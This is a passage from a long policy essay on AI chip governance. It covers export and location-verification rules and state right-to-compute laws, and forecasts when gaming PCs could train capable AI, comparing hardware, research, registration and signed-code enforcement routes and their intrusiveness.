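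The Chip Security Act would be different because it would attach the mechanism to the product. The March 2026 version covers only chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, so a gamer in Ohio would have no new duty, while a gamer in Germany might own a card that answers pings from a server. Nvidia might also find it simpler to build the same mechanism into every card. Few people would lose the ability to do anything they do now, but the number of individuals affected could rise from almost none to everyone who buys a top gaming card abroad, because the covered chips are defined by performance. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that exempts consumer products, and the technical gap between these cards and AI chips gives it a reason to do so for now.

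The bill has changed a good deal. An amendment that the House Rules Committee received in August 2025 would have required location verification before export. By June 2026 the bill's sponsor was offering a more cautious text, Huizenga (2026), *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which began with an assessment of possible mechanisms, in "robust consultation with the public". In November the bill was one of three on chip security that negotiators were considering for the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach three chip-export bills. These are probably the same three. The best known of them is a separate measure that would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

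Chip companies object to the Chip Security Act mainly on technical and security grounds. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him privately that they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. Still, Nvidia now requires neoclouds to use software that estimates where chips are, so infeasibility is no longer a very good argument.

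Nvidia's more serious objection is that hidden controls make hardware unsafe. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors, which he called a gift to hackers. He compared them with the Clipper chip, a 1990s device that would have encrypted telephone calls while the American government kept a key. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* also warns about attackers. Shao (2026) does too in *Chip Wall*, a note in a New York University law journal, and calls the bill well-intentioned.

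The Clipper comparison is apt for a kill switch but less so for a ping, because a ping exposes roughly where a machine is, while the Clipper chip would have exposed what people said. Still, any extra code that answers outside messages could contain a flaw, and an attacker who exploited it might learn or do far more than Congress intended. Nvidia's own tool avoids some of this risk because the operator installs it as ordinary software and can inspect or remove it, but this means a smuggler can remove it too.

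### Right-to-compute laws

While Congress debates how closely to track chips, some American states have tried to limit government control over people's computers. Montana passed the first such law, the Right to Compute Act, in April 2025. It protects the private ownership and use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes, and defines them very broadly to include hardware, software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and machine learning.

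A Montana government that restricts any of these has to show that the restriction is necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. American courts call this kind of test strict scrutiny and apply it to laws that limit fundamental rights such as free speech. Most restrictions fail it. The Act lists some compelling interests, such as stopping fraud, protecting people from harmful deepfakes, and dealing with nuisances caused by data centres. It also requires anyone who lets an AI system control critical infrastructure to write a risk management policy.

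A ban on training AI at home would struggle to pass the Montana test. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would have a better chance, because a court could see that it left nearly everybody alone. A high threshold therefore helps a rule pass the test, just as it strengthens the case for governing chips. But the law also protects algorithms, so a state rule against publishing a training method would face the same test. Because the law covers private ownership in general, both a teenager with one graphics card and a company with 100,000 H100s could rely on it.

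Montana's Act has no practical effect on the rules described here. Montana can bind its state and local governments, but export controls are federal, and federal law overrides state law. The Act would matter if a state tried to regulate AI training itself.

The American Legislative Exchange Council, a group that drafts conservative bills for state lawmakers, has turned Montana's law into a model for other states. Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025, and New Hampshire legislators proposed adding a right to compute to the state constitution. A constitutional right would be harder for a later legislature to repeal than Montana's statute, but neither could stop Congress from requiring pings.

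### The rules compared

The grades below are rough judgements of intrusion on individuals, not companies. "High" always means more intrusion, so "high" under recourse means that people have little recourse.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | People touched | What others learn | What it prevents | Who holds the records | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 export rule (in force) | Low, or medium if chatbot users must identify themselves | Low: mostly names of renters | Low, except for military and police users | Medium: exporters and the US government | High |
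| 2024 cloud proposal (not adopted under Biden) | High: every foreign cloud customer | Medium: contact details, payment, IP addresses | Low | Medium: cloud companies, with some reports to government | High |
| November 2026 remote-access rule (in force, open to comment until January 2027) | Low: mainly owners of corporate customers | Low: ownership | Low | Medium: data centres and the US government | High |
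| Chip Security Act (pending) | Low, or medium if it covers gaming cards | Low: rough location, perhaps the user's name | Low | Medium: chip sellers and the US government | Depends on the final text |

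## How soon general AI could be trained on ordinary hardware

None of these rules deals with people who train general AI at home, because home computers are far too slow. The revoked American order set its reporting threshold at training runs of 10²⁶ operations, nearly 80,000 times what a gaming PC can perform in a year. But the gap shrinks every year, mostly because of better algorithms and partly because of better hardware.

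### The crossing point

Suppose that some level of AI capability takes *C* FLOP to train today, and that a home computer delivers *D* FLOP in a year of running. Each year, better algorithms divide the compute needed by a factor *a* (the gain in algorithmic efficiency), and better hardware multiplies what a home computer delivers by a factor *h*. After *t* years, training needs *C*/*a*ᵗ and the home computer delivers *D* × *h*ᵗ. The two are equal when

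*t* = ln(*C*/*D*) ÷ ln(*a* × *h*)

This is the crossing point, when somebody could start training an AI of that level at home and finish within a year.

As an example, let *C* be 10²⁶. A good gaming PC might have a peak speed of 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and reach 40% of that in practice, so over the 31.5 million seconds in a year *D* is about 1.3 × 10²¹. If algorithms improve threefold a year and home hardware improves by a third, *a* × *h* is 4. The wait is then ln(77,000) ÷ ln(4), or about eight years, which puts the crossing point around the end of 2034.

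Because of the logarithms, even large errors in *C* and *D* change the wait only modestly. A capability that takes ten times as much compute would arrive 1.7 years later, and a hobbyist with ten gaming PCs could start 1.7 years earlier. The growth rates matter much more. The wait would be 16 years if *a* × *h* were 2, and under five years if it were 10.

The crossing point is when a home computer could train an AI to a fixed level of capability, not when it could train the best AI of the day. Home computers are catching up with any fixed level but falling further behind the best AI. The compute used for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and the companies that train them also benefit from better algorithms. The fixed level matters if Byrnes is right that a dangerous AI stays dangerous when a smarter one exists elsewhere.

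### How fast the gap is closing

Estimates of *a* vary widely. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, compares three estimates that the compute needed for a given capability halves every six to eight months, which makes *a* about 3 or 4. One of them comes from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measured how fast the price of running open models fell and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That gave about 3, but the price of running models is only indirect evidence about training. Epoch AI got about 6 using its own index of model capability and data on training compute.

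Anson Ho reviewed many such estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, and found that they ranged from about 1.1 to 300. Ho's best guess is 10, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. This guess is higher than most estimates because Ho tried to include post-training, the later stage in which developers, for example, teach a model to reason. Ho admits that the guess might change from day to day.

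The highest estimate here comes from MIRI, a research institute that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* considers only models that reached a given level of capability with less compute than any earlier model. This suits the question because people training at home would also be catching up with what others had done. But the 60× figure depends on subjective weights for the capability levels. Ho also warns that trend lines of this kind often rest on a handful of models and can give ludicrous results, such as 30,000-fold progress in a year.

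With *C*, *D* and *h* as in the example, these estimates put the crossing point anywhere from less than three years away to more than eleven.

| Estimate | *a* | Years to the crossing point |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of Ho's range (Epoch AI) | 2 | 11.5 |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 8.1 |
| Capability index (Epoch AI) | 6 | 5.4 |
| Ho's best guess (Epoch AI) | 10 | 4.3 |
| MIRI | 60 | 2.6 |

The faster estimates look doubtful for home computers, based on a rough check. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020. If *a* had been 10 ever since, the gaming PC in the example could now train an equally good model in about two hours. If *a* had been 3, the PC would need about four months, which is much more plausible. Eight years therefore seems a better central guess than four, at least for the methods behind today's language models.

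Hardware is the smaller source of uncertainty. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, after inflation. But performance per dollar barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Gaming cards probably improve more slowly than data-centre chips. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports that data-centre chips are pulling ahead and that chipmakers have a commercial reason to maintain the gap, because a company that can do its AI work on cheap cards won't buy expensive ones. Nvidia has deliberately limited the AI performance of some gaming cards. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* expects the supply of consumer computing power only to double by the mid-2030s, which is growth of about 8% a year. If each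 home computer improved at that rate, and *a* were 3, the wait would be 9.6 years. At the 49% that Epoch AI found for AI chips, it would be 7.5 years.

### Why the gains may not reach small machines

The formula assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute on a gaming PC as in a data centre. There is some evidence against this. Ho describes an experiment from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 paper that compared the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continues, the total gain at 10²³ FLOP would be more than 20,000-fold.

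Most of that gain came from two changes, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. If this is typical, much of the progress that seems to come from new inventions comes from using a few old ones at ever larger scale, and someone whose computer stays small would miss most of it.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the idea with an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ FLOP but improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵. If the gain rises steadily in between, a home computer working with 10²¹ FLOP would get a gain of about 80. That is about a twelfth of the gain at 10²⁵ FLOP, which adds almost two years to the wait in the example. The wait would double to 16 years if algorithms improved by only 50% a year for runs small enough for a home computer.

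The experiment is fairly weak evidence, though. Its largest runs used 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure for 10²³ FLOP is an extrapolation by a factor of 100,000. Ho also points out that AI improved over the year before the review without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

Better data should also help people training AI at home once somebody publishes it, but AI companies spend billions of dollars on data and have little reason to publish the best of it. Some of the savings also come from distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Distillation works only if somebody has already trained the larger model, usually in a data centre, and lets other people use it. A ban on publishing powerful new models would therefore slow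 home training as well as home use.

Limits on data centres would also slow algorithmic progress. In the AI Futures Project's model, algorithms improve about half as fast once compute stops growing. That would reduce *a* from 3 to about 1.7 and lengthen the wait from eight years to more than thirteen.

AI could instead bring the crossing point forward by taking over AI research. Progress would then accelerate if each increase in research effort improved algorithms enough to make the next increase possible. Published estimates disagree on whether this condition holds, according to Ho, who adds that a shortage of compute for experiments might slow automated researchers. If it didn't, the crossing point could arrive much sooner than any past trend suggests.

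### Running a model at home and training one

In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The true lag may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models often tune them to do well on particular benchmarks.

More recent figures cover open-weight models of any size, including ones much too big for a gaming card. The best of them have been about four months behind the best closed models since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the lag on cyber-security tasks was six to seven months in October. The only figure for home computers is a forecast by Ahmad Osman. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), he predicted that a single RTX 5090 card would run something as good as GLM 5.2, one of the largest open models, in about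 18 months, or by late 2027. Adding the four-month gap between open and closed models puts a home card nearly two years behind the best closed models. The lag may be shorter, because Osman calls his forecast conservative.

These lags don't mean that people are close to training such models at home. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b runs on a gaming card, but Ho notes that training it took about as much compute as training GPT-3. That would take the gaming PC in the example more than 200 years.

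A computer runs a model roughly once to write each word. Training repeats this for trillions of words, and each pass takes about three times as much computation because the computer must also work out how to adjust the model's numbers. Training also needs more memory, around 16 bytes per number with standard methods, whereas a user can compress a finished model to about half a byte per number. A graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory can therefore run a model with tens of billions of numbers, but can train one with only about two billion unless the owner uses slower methods that save memory.

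### Gaming cards and AI chips

Some supporters of an international treaty on AI chips have said that an H100 chip is tens to thousands of times faster at AI work than a standard computer. Critics replied that this compares the H100 with ordinary processors, while anyone training AI at home would use a graphics card. One supporter then agreed that the H100 is probably less than ten times faster than the best gaming cards, and guessed that it is 3 to 300 times faster than most laptops.

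The specifications support the smaller figure. An RTX 4090 performs about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as an H100. IAPS estimated that data-centre chips would be about three times faster than gaming cards at training large models in 2025, and five times faster by 2035. Gaming cards sell for less than a tenth of the price, so a dollar spent on them buys three to six times more theoretical performance.

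AI chips have a bigger advantage in memory and connection speed. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with 32 on an RTX 5090 and 16 on an RTX 5080. H100s in the same server can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second, while the newest gaming cards can exchange little more than 100 because they have to use the computer's ordinary expansion slots. These differences matter because a large model has to be spread over many chips, which sit idle while they wait for one another's results.

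Even so, most of the 80,000-fold gap between a gaming PC and a run of 10²⁶ operations comes from the number of chips rather than their quality. In the example, an H100 is ten times faster than the gaming PC, and running 20,000 of them for five months accounts for the remaining factor of about 8,000.

An organisation with enough money could therefore train large models on gaming cards. IAPS, writing before GPT-5 came out, estimated that Chinese buyers could gather hundreds of thousands or millions of them over ten years, enough to reproduce GPT-4 quickly but not to keep up with the most advanced models. The buyers would have to solve software problems and find a way to fit the cards into servers, and Nvidia's driver licence forbids using the cards in data centres. A million gaming cards would also need at least as much power and space as a large cluster of AI chips, so inspectors could look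 for them in the same way, without investigating people who own one card.

### Pooling home computers

Thousands of people could also train a model together over the internet, with no large building for inspectors to find. The main obstacle is slow connections. In the simplest method, every computer must share its adjustments to the model after each batch of data. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025).

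Developers have found ways for computers that train a model together to send each other much less data. With a method called DiLoCo, each computer works through as many as 500 batches before it shares its adjustments to the model, which cuts the traffic up to 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse. The computers can also round off the adjustments or send only the largest ones. Other methods split up the model so that graphics cards with little memory can take part.

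These methods waste some compute, and the waste grows with the number of participants. Training on eight computers, or groups of computers, instead of one has the same effect as losing a third of the compute. Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a data centre to get the same result. It still concludes that slow connections probably won't prevent much larger training runs.

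Decentralized training runs have been small so far. In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest runs had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. They included INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters) and Consilience (40 billion). Covenant AI was training a model with 72 billion at the time. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander gave the same fraction of frontier scale and added that the record run used AI chips in different places, not home computers. Volunteers have helped train a model, but it had only 7.5 billion parameters.

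Training AI over the internet has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, four times as fast as training at the frontier. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because the organisers would run out of computers to recruit. Folding@home, a protein simulation project and the largest volunteer computing project ever, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at its peak. The Bitcoin network, whose members are paid, has equipment worth about $30 billion. That much money spent on AI chips could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

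Pools could reach a fixed level of capability much sooner than they reach the frontier. If their training compute grew twentyfold a year, it would rise from 6 × 10²³ FLOP to the old American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in less than two years, by late 2027. The threshold is five times the compute Folding@home could have supplied in 100 days, so the organisers would probably have to pay people to join, as Bitcoin does. A pool could therefore pass the threshold several years before a single gaming PC could train an equally capable model, but the pool would be hard to keep secret.

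Phones and ordinary laptops would add less than one might expect from how many there are. Alexander reports that Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. He can just about imagine the Chinese government recruiting that many, but not secretly. The estimate applies to current methods. If algorithms improved threefold a year, and the gains carried over to such small devices, the share needed to match today's frontier would fall to between 0.2 and 0.4% in three years, which is still many millions of devices.

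### Brain-like algorithms

The brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects might need far less compute than a language model. Estimates usually start from the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between its neurons. Byrnes assumes that each synapse carries at most about one signal per second and that a computer needs about one operation to replicate each signal. That gives about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which a gaming PC can perform.

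Some of Byrnes's critics think the figure should be about 1,000 times higher, near 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. One argues that the chemistry of learning makes a synapse much too complicated to represent with a single operation per second. Another thinks graphics cards are badly suited to the job because most of the brain's connections are inactive at any moment, and a card would waste most of its computation on them.

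Twenty years of learning at these speeds takes between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which would take the example gaming PC 50 to 50,000 years. The low compute estimate is about the size of the INTELLECT-1 run, so a small company could already afford it. The high estimate is below the 2023 US executive order's reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, so the order would not have required a report even if the critics are right.

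Byrnes treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as an upper limit. Memory is also in dispute. One critic, assuming one byte per synapse, estimates 68 terabytes, as much as 2,000 RTX 5090 cards hold. Byrnes replies that language models already store a great deal of knowledge in a tiny fraction of that space.

Nobody can settle these disagreements by measurement, because no such system exists. The values of *a* above don't help, since they describe progress in language models. In the discussion of Zvi's post, a commenter defending Plan A's forecasts argued that sudden breakthroughs needing little compute have been rare, and that people have long thought about brain-like designs without success. The commenter allowed that advances in neuroscience might make the problem easier. This record is a good reason to think the discovery is difficult, but it doesn't show that the algorithm would need much compute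 once found.

### How a fixed threshold drifts

A fixed compute threshold, like the $10,000 threshold for bank reports, gradually covers more people and companies. Epoch AI projects that the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will grow from about 10 by 2026 to over 200 by 2030. The real number would probably be higher, because developers may not publicly document models that are far from the frontier.

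The same threshold also misses increasingly capable systems. If *a* is 3, a developer in 2030 could use about 10²⁴ FLOP, or 1% of the threshold, to match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026. Compute has already become a less reliable guide to capability. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

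Changing the threshold can fix only one of these problems. To keep the rule limited to a few leading companies, a government would have to raise the threshold fivefold a year, to about 6 × 10²⁸ by 2030. To keep covering AI as capable as the 2026 models, the government would have to lower it to about 10²⁴. At the rates in the example, the rule with the lowered threshold would cover a university lab with 100 H100s in about three years, and the owner of a gaming PC about five years after that.

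## What enforcement would require once ordinary computers suffice

Suppose a gaming PC can train a general AI system that governments consider too dangerous to allow. On the central estimate, this could happen around the end of 2034, though limits on large clusters might delay it much longer. A rule against such training would then apply to anyone with a good graphics card, so premise 5 of the argument for chips would fail. A government could still choose whether to regulate hardware, knowledge, people or activity, but each option would reach private individuals.

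### How many people each route would touch

The number of owners a hardware rule has to cover depends on how much speed the training needs. Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, had about 132 million monthly users in 2021, and roughly 1% of the computers in its 2025 hardware surveys had an RTX 4090, which suggests that a little over a million people own this card. Nvidia announced in January 2024 that more than 100 million PCs contained one of its RTX graphics processors, though many of these are slower than the gaming PC in the earlier example. If any ordinary computer is enough, the rule has to cover more than a billion Windows devices, by Microsoft's count.

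Researchers are much rarer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty that would ban some AI research, and estimated how many people inspectors might have to follow. They work at MIRI, an institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Six AI companies had named 2,708 contributors in their model reports. After allowing for companies that name nobody, Scher and colleagues estimated that the leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom they think only a few hundred are critical.

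| Group | Rough number |
|---|---|
| Technical staff of leading AI companies | 5,000 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | 70,000 |
| Owners of an RTX 4090 | 1 million |
| Users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models (April 2025) | 8 million |
| PCs with an RTX graphics processor | 100 million |
| Active Windows devices | 1 billion |

A rule on every RTX card would therefore affect about 1,400 times as many people as a rule on everyone who attends AI conferences. But if somebody published a recipe that a competent hobbyist could follow, the number of people who could use it would probably be closer to the number of Hugging Face users. A government that needed to control only the fastest cards might then affect fewer people by regulating hardware than by regulating people with the skill to follow the recipe.

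### The routes compared

The grades below are again rough judgements, and "high" always means more intrusion. They assume that one home computer is enough and that the government seriously tries to enforce the rule.

| Route | People touched | What others learn | What it prevents | Who holds the records or off switch | Recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware: redesigned chips | High | Low | Medium: most AI training on new cards | Low: nobody | Low: no decisions about individuals |
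| Hardware: signed code | High | Low, or medium if programmers must submit their work | Medium to high: unapproved programs | High: whoever approves code | Depends on a right of appeal |
| Hardware: registered owners and home inspections | High | High | Low | High: police or a regulator | Medium: the courts |
| Knowledge: a ban on publishing or keeping the method | Low at first, high once it spreads | Low for published papers, high for private messages | High | Medium | High if the state classifies the method |
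| People: monitoring researchers | Low | High: jobs, movements, interviews | High | High | High |
| Activity: a ban on training or keeping such AI at home | High | High for anyone the police search | Low for most, severe for a few | Medium | Medium: a criminal trial |

On the first measure, the advantage of governing chips reverses, at least while few people have the necessary skill. On the second and third, governing chips mostly remains less intrusive. A gamer whose new card trains neural networks slowly loses very little and gives up no personal information, whereas a researcher who has to report job changes to an inspector loses a good deal of privacy and may lose a career. Whether controls on people become less intrusive than controls on chips therefore depends on the measure, because there is no common scale for weighing a slightly worse graphics card for 100 million people against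 a monitored life for 70,000.

This defence of hardware rules fails, however, if enforcing them requires home inspections. Registration with inspections scores badly on nearly every measure and affects more people than supervising researchers would. The defence therefore depends largely on whether restrictions built into the chip can work without anyone checking on its owner.

### Capping and redesigning consumer chips

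Plan A has a fallback for consumer chips, but it addresses a slightly different danger, which is that someone could secretly combine a great many phones and computers to train one frontier model. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the fallback would take effect if production of consumer hardware seemed on track to roughly double. At present growth rates, doubling would take until the mid-2030s, but an economic boom driven by AI could bring it forward.

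One possible response is cap-and-trade. The government would limit the total computing power of the consumer chips sold each year, issue permits that add up to the limit, and let manufacturers trade them. Buyers would notice only a higher price. Alexander compares the effect to a tax and points out that nobody would need a licence to own a laptop or lose a laptop they already had. He expects the cap to last only until manufacturers have redesigned their chips to make them unable to train AI. Companies could sell the redesigned chips without limit.

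Cap-and-trade is about as unintrusive as a rule affecting hundreds of millions of people can be, because it creates no list of owners and doesn't restrict what anyone runs. But it helps only if a dangerous training run needs a large share of the world's chips. If one graphics card is enough, halving the number of cards still leaves tens of millions of people able to carry out such a run.

A related weakness is that the trigger depends on production, while most of the danger comes from better algorithms. If algorithms improve threefold a year, eight months of progress makes home training easier by as much as a doubling of production does. Plan A would slow that progress by capping AI companies' compute, but it would also require those companies to publish their research, which would give people with home computers the same methods.

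Redesigned chips would still be useful when one card is enough, if a redesign is possible. Many of Alexander's readers doubted it, because graphics and AI use much the same arithmetic. To rotate an object on the screen, a graphics card multiplies the coordinates of the object's corners by a small grid of numbers, called a matrix. A neural network also multiplies matrices, but much larger ones, and a program can break a large multiplication into many small ones. Many recent games also run neural networks to sharpen the picture. A chip that couldn't do this arithmetic would be useless for games.

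Other readers answered that a redesign doesn't have to make training impossible. The chip industry has spent years learning which features make a chip good at AI, so regulators could restrict only those features. A gaming card could have less memory, for example, or slower connections to other cards. Nvidia already limits some gaming cards in this way for commercial reasons.

This reply is right about today's cards, but it depends on slower training being good enough. At the growth rates in the earlier example, making every home computer a hundred times slower at training would delay the crossing point by only 3.3 years, and cards that slow might also be bad at running the neural networks in games. A redesign therefore works best if something else is slowing algorithmic progress.

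The alternative is a chip that slows down when it detects AI training. Nvidia tried something like this in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up gaming cards. It sold the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and by May 2022 the mining company NiceHash offered software that restored full speed on most of the limited cards. Ethereum mining was one fixed calculation, so it should have been much easier to detect than AI training, which takes many forms. But Nvidia had little to lose if the limiter failed, and would probably try harder if the law required one.

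The limiter shows how light such a control can be, since it reported nothing to Nvidia and gamers could ignore it. Still, one reader of Alexander's essay gave it as a reason for buying cards from AMD instead. The reader, who ran old server hardware at home, objected to any mechanism that decides what owners may do with their own computers. That is a real loss on the third measure, and it would affect more than hobbyists. A biologist training a small model on protein data would face the same restriction unless the rule made an exception, and then somebody would have to decide who qualified for it.

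### Signed code

Habryka, who thinks society can avoid reaching this point, suggested a different restriction, under which AI chips that cost more than $1,000 would run only signed code. Whoever approves a program uses a secret key to produce a signature, a number that is valid only for that exact program. The chip contains a matching public key, which lets it check the signature but not forge one. If anyone changes the program, the signature is no longer valid and the chip won't run it.

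Habryka doesn't think this would be meaningfully invasive. He points out that iPhones, Android phones and games consoles run only signed code, and hardly any of the many people who play on consoles feel oppressed by them.

Another participant replied that no law requires those limits, and that people who dislike them can buy an unrestricted computer. This is a strong reply, because a programmer whom Apple turns away can write the same program for a PC, but would have no such alternative if a legal requirement covered all powerful chips. The participant conceded that the rule might not be invasive if ordinary processors remained unrestricted and only a few chipmakers had to comply. That concession holds only while ordinary processors are too slow to train dangerous AI.

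Android is also a weaker precedent than it sounds. Android apps must be signed, but developers could traditionally sign their own without asking anyone. The signature shows that nobody has altered the app since it was signed, but not that anyone has approved it. Enforcing a rule against AI training would require someone to approve software before it could run, as console manufacturers do with games.

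It is hard to say which software the authorities would approve. Most AI developers use general software such as PyTorch and write a short script specifying what to train. If the authorities sign PyTorch, anyone can train anything with it. If they have to sign every script, a student needs permission for each homework exercise, and the authorities receive a copy of everyone's work. They could instead sign only a limited version of PyTorch that blocks long training runs. An owner might get around this by saving the half-trained model and continuing in a new run, so the chip would also need to keep a record of earlier runs.

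The price limit has problems too. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999, above Habryka's limit, and the RTX 5080 at $999, just below it. Two RTX 5080s together have more computing power than one RTX 5090. If home hardware improves by a third each year, $999 will buy about 18 times as much computing power in ten years. The government would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would cover more ordinary buyers.

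Signed code does worst on the fourth measure. Whoever holds the secret key decides what millions of people can run, and could refuse to approve an encryption program as easily as an AI training program. The UK, the United States and China would probably each want their own key. Habryka meant signed code as a way to stop home training from ever becoming feasible, and at that stage it might apply to fairly few chips.

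### Computers already sold

Neither a redesign nor signed code affects computers that people already own, and those computers become more dangerous as algorithms improve. If algorithms get three times more efficient each year, a gaming PC bought in 2026 could match a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten years, only two years later than a PC whose owner keeps upgrading it.

Many of today's cards would still work by then. If a tenth break or are scrapped each year, about a third would be left after ten years, or more than 30 million of the RTX cards in Nvidia's count. To avoid most of this problem, a rule on new chips would have to start at least a decade before home training became feasible, when the case for it would look speculative. If a government waited, it would have to buy the old cards back, ban them or keep track of their owners.

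### Registering owners

Registration alone would seem to intrude little. A shop would record who bought a graphics card, and the owner would report a later sale, much as people do with cars. The register would show only where the cards are, so to find out whether someone is using one to train AI, the authorities would have to look at what it is doing.

Random checks work well in data centres but badly in homes. Checking 500 records at random would probably expose a company that cheated on 1% of its work, because the company would have millions of suspicious records. A person training AI at home has one computer. If the run takes a year and 100 million people own suitable cards, inspectors would have to visit 50 million homes during the run to have an even chance of catching that person. If they visited a million homes, they would have a 1% chance, and at least 999,999 of the visits would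 be to people who weren't training AI.

Two historical registers show how much such controls can differ in practice. In March 1983 Romania's communist government issued a decree on typewriters and copying machines. Typewriter owners needed a permit from the militia, as the police were called, and had to submit a typed sample every year and after every repair. The militia could refuse a permit to anyone it considered a danger to public order or state security.

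The secret police could use the samples to trace an anonymous leaflet to a particular typewriter, because each machine had small irregularities in its letters. In her memoir *Burying the Typewriter*, the poet Carmen Bugan describes how her parents typed leaflets against the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu on an unregistered machine, which they hid in the garden. The new government repealed the decree within days of Ceaușescu's fall in December 1989.

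Since 2006, the United States has registered buyers of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant that is also an ingredient of methamphetamine. Under the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act, pharmacies keep it behind the counter, check each buyer's identity and record the name, address, time and quantity. A person may buy up to 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days. An adult taking the maximum recommended dose every day would use 7.2 grams over 30 days, so hardly any patient reaches the limit.

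This register has had drawbacks too. In 2009 police in Indiana, where state law was stricter, arrested Sally Harpold, a grandmother, for buying two packets of medicine for relatives within a week. Manufacturers also replaced pseudoephedrine in many products with phenylephrine, which anyone could buy off the shelf but advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration judged ineffective in 2023. Still, very few Americans would call the law tyrannical.

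Both governments recorded who had what, so keeping a register can't be what made one of them oppressive. The Romanian records could show who had written a text, and the people who held them were looking for political opponents. The militia could deny an applicant it distrusted the right to own a typewriter, and the applicant had no independent court to appeal to. An American pharmacy's log shows that a customer probably had a cold. The pharmacist has no role in policing customers' politics, and a person accused of buying too much can defend themselves in court.

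The American log is also tolerable because the danger depends on quantity. Making methamphetamine takes far more pseudoephedrine than treating a cold, so a purchase limit can stop methamphetamine cooks without burdening patients. Even so, the limit worked only partly. According to the US Government Accountability Office, police found about 24,000 methamphetamine labs and related sites in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007, but more than 15,000 in 2010. Cooks had learned to make smaller batches and to pay groups of people to each buy the permitted amount.

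A log of graphics cards could work in a similar way while training a dangerous AI took a few hundred of them. Sellers would report anyone who bought that many, and ordinary gamers would be recorded but not investigated. Once a single card was enough, no purchase limit could distinguish gamers from people training dangerous AI. Everyone in the log would be a suspect, and the authorities would have to examine what each machine produced, as the Romanian militia did. People keep their letters, diaries and photographs on their computers, so examining a computer would reveal far more than a page of typing.

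### Why a chip treaty also restricts research

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 is meant to avoid all this by stopping AI development before home computers matter. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Anyone could train any model below 10²² FLOP, a limit that the gaming PC in the earlier example would need nearly eight years to reach.

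A similar rule would apply to chips. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose this limit partly to spare hobbyists. They see no clear line between AI chips and other chips, so the limit would apply to total computing power, whatever the chips were designed for.

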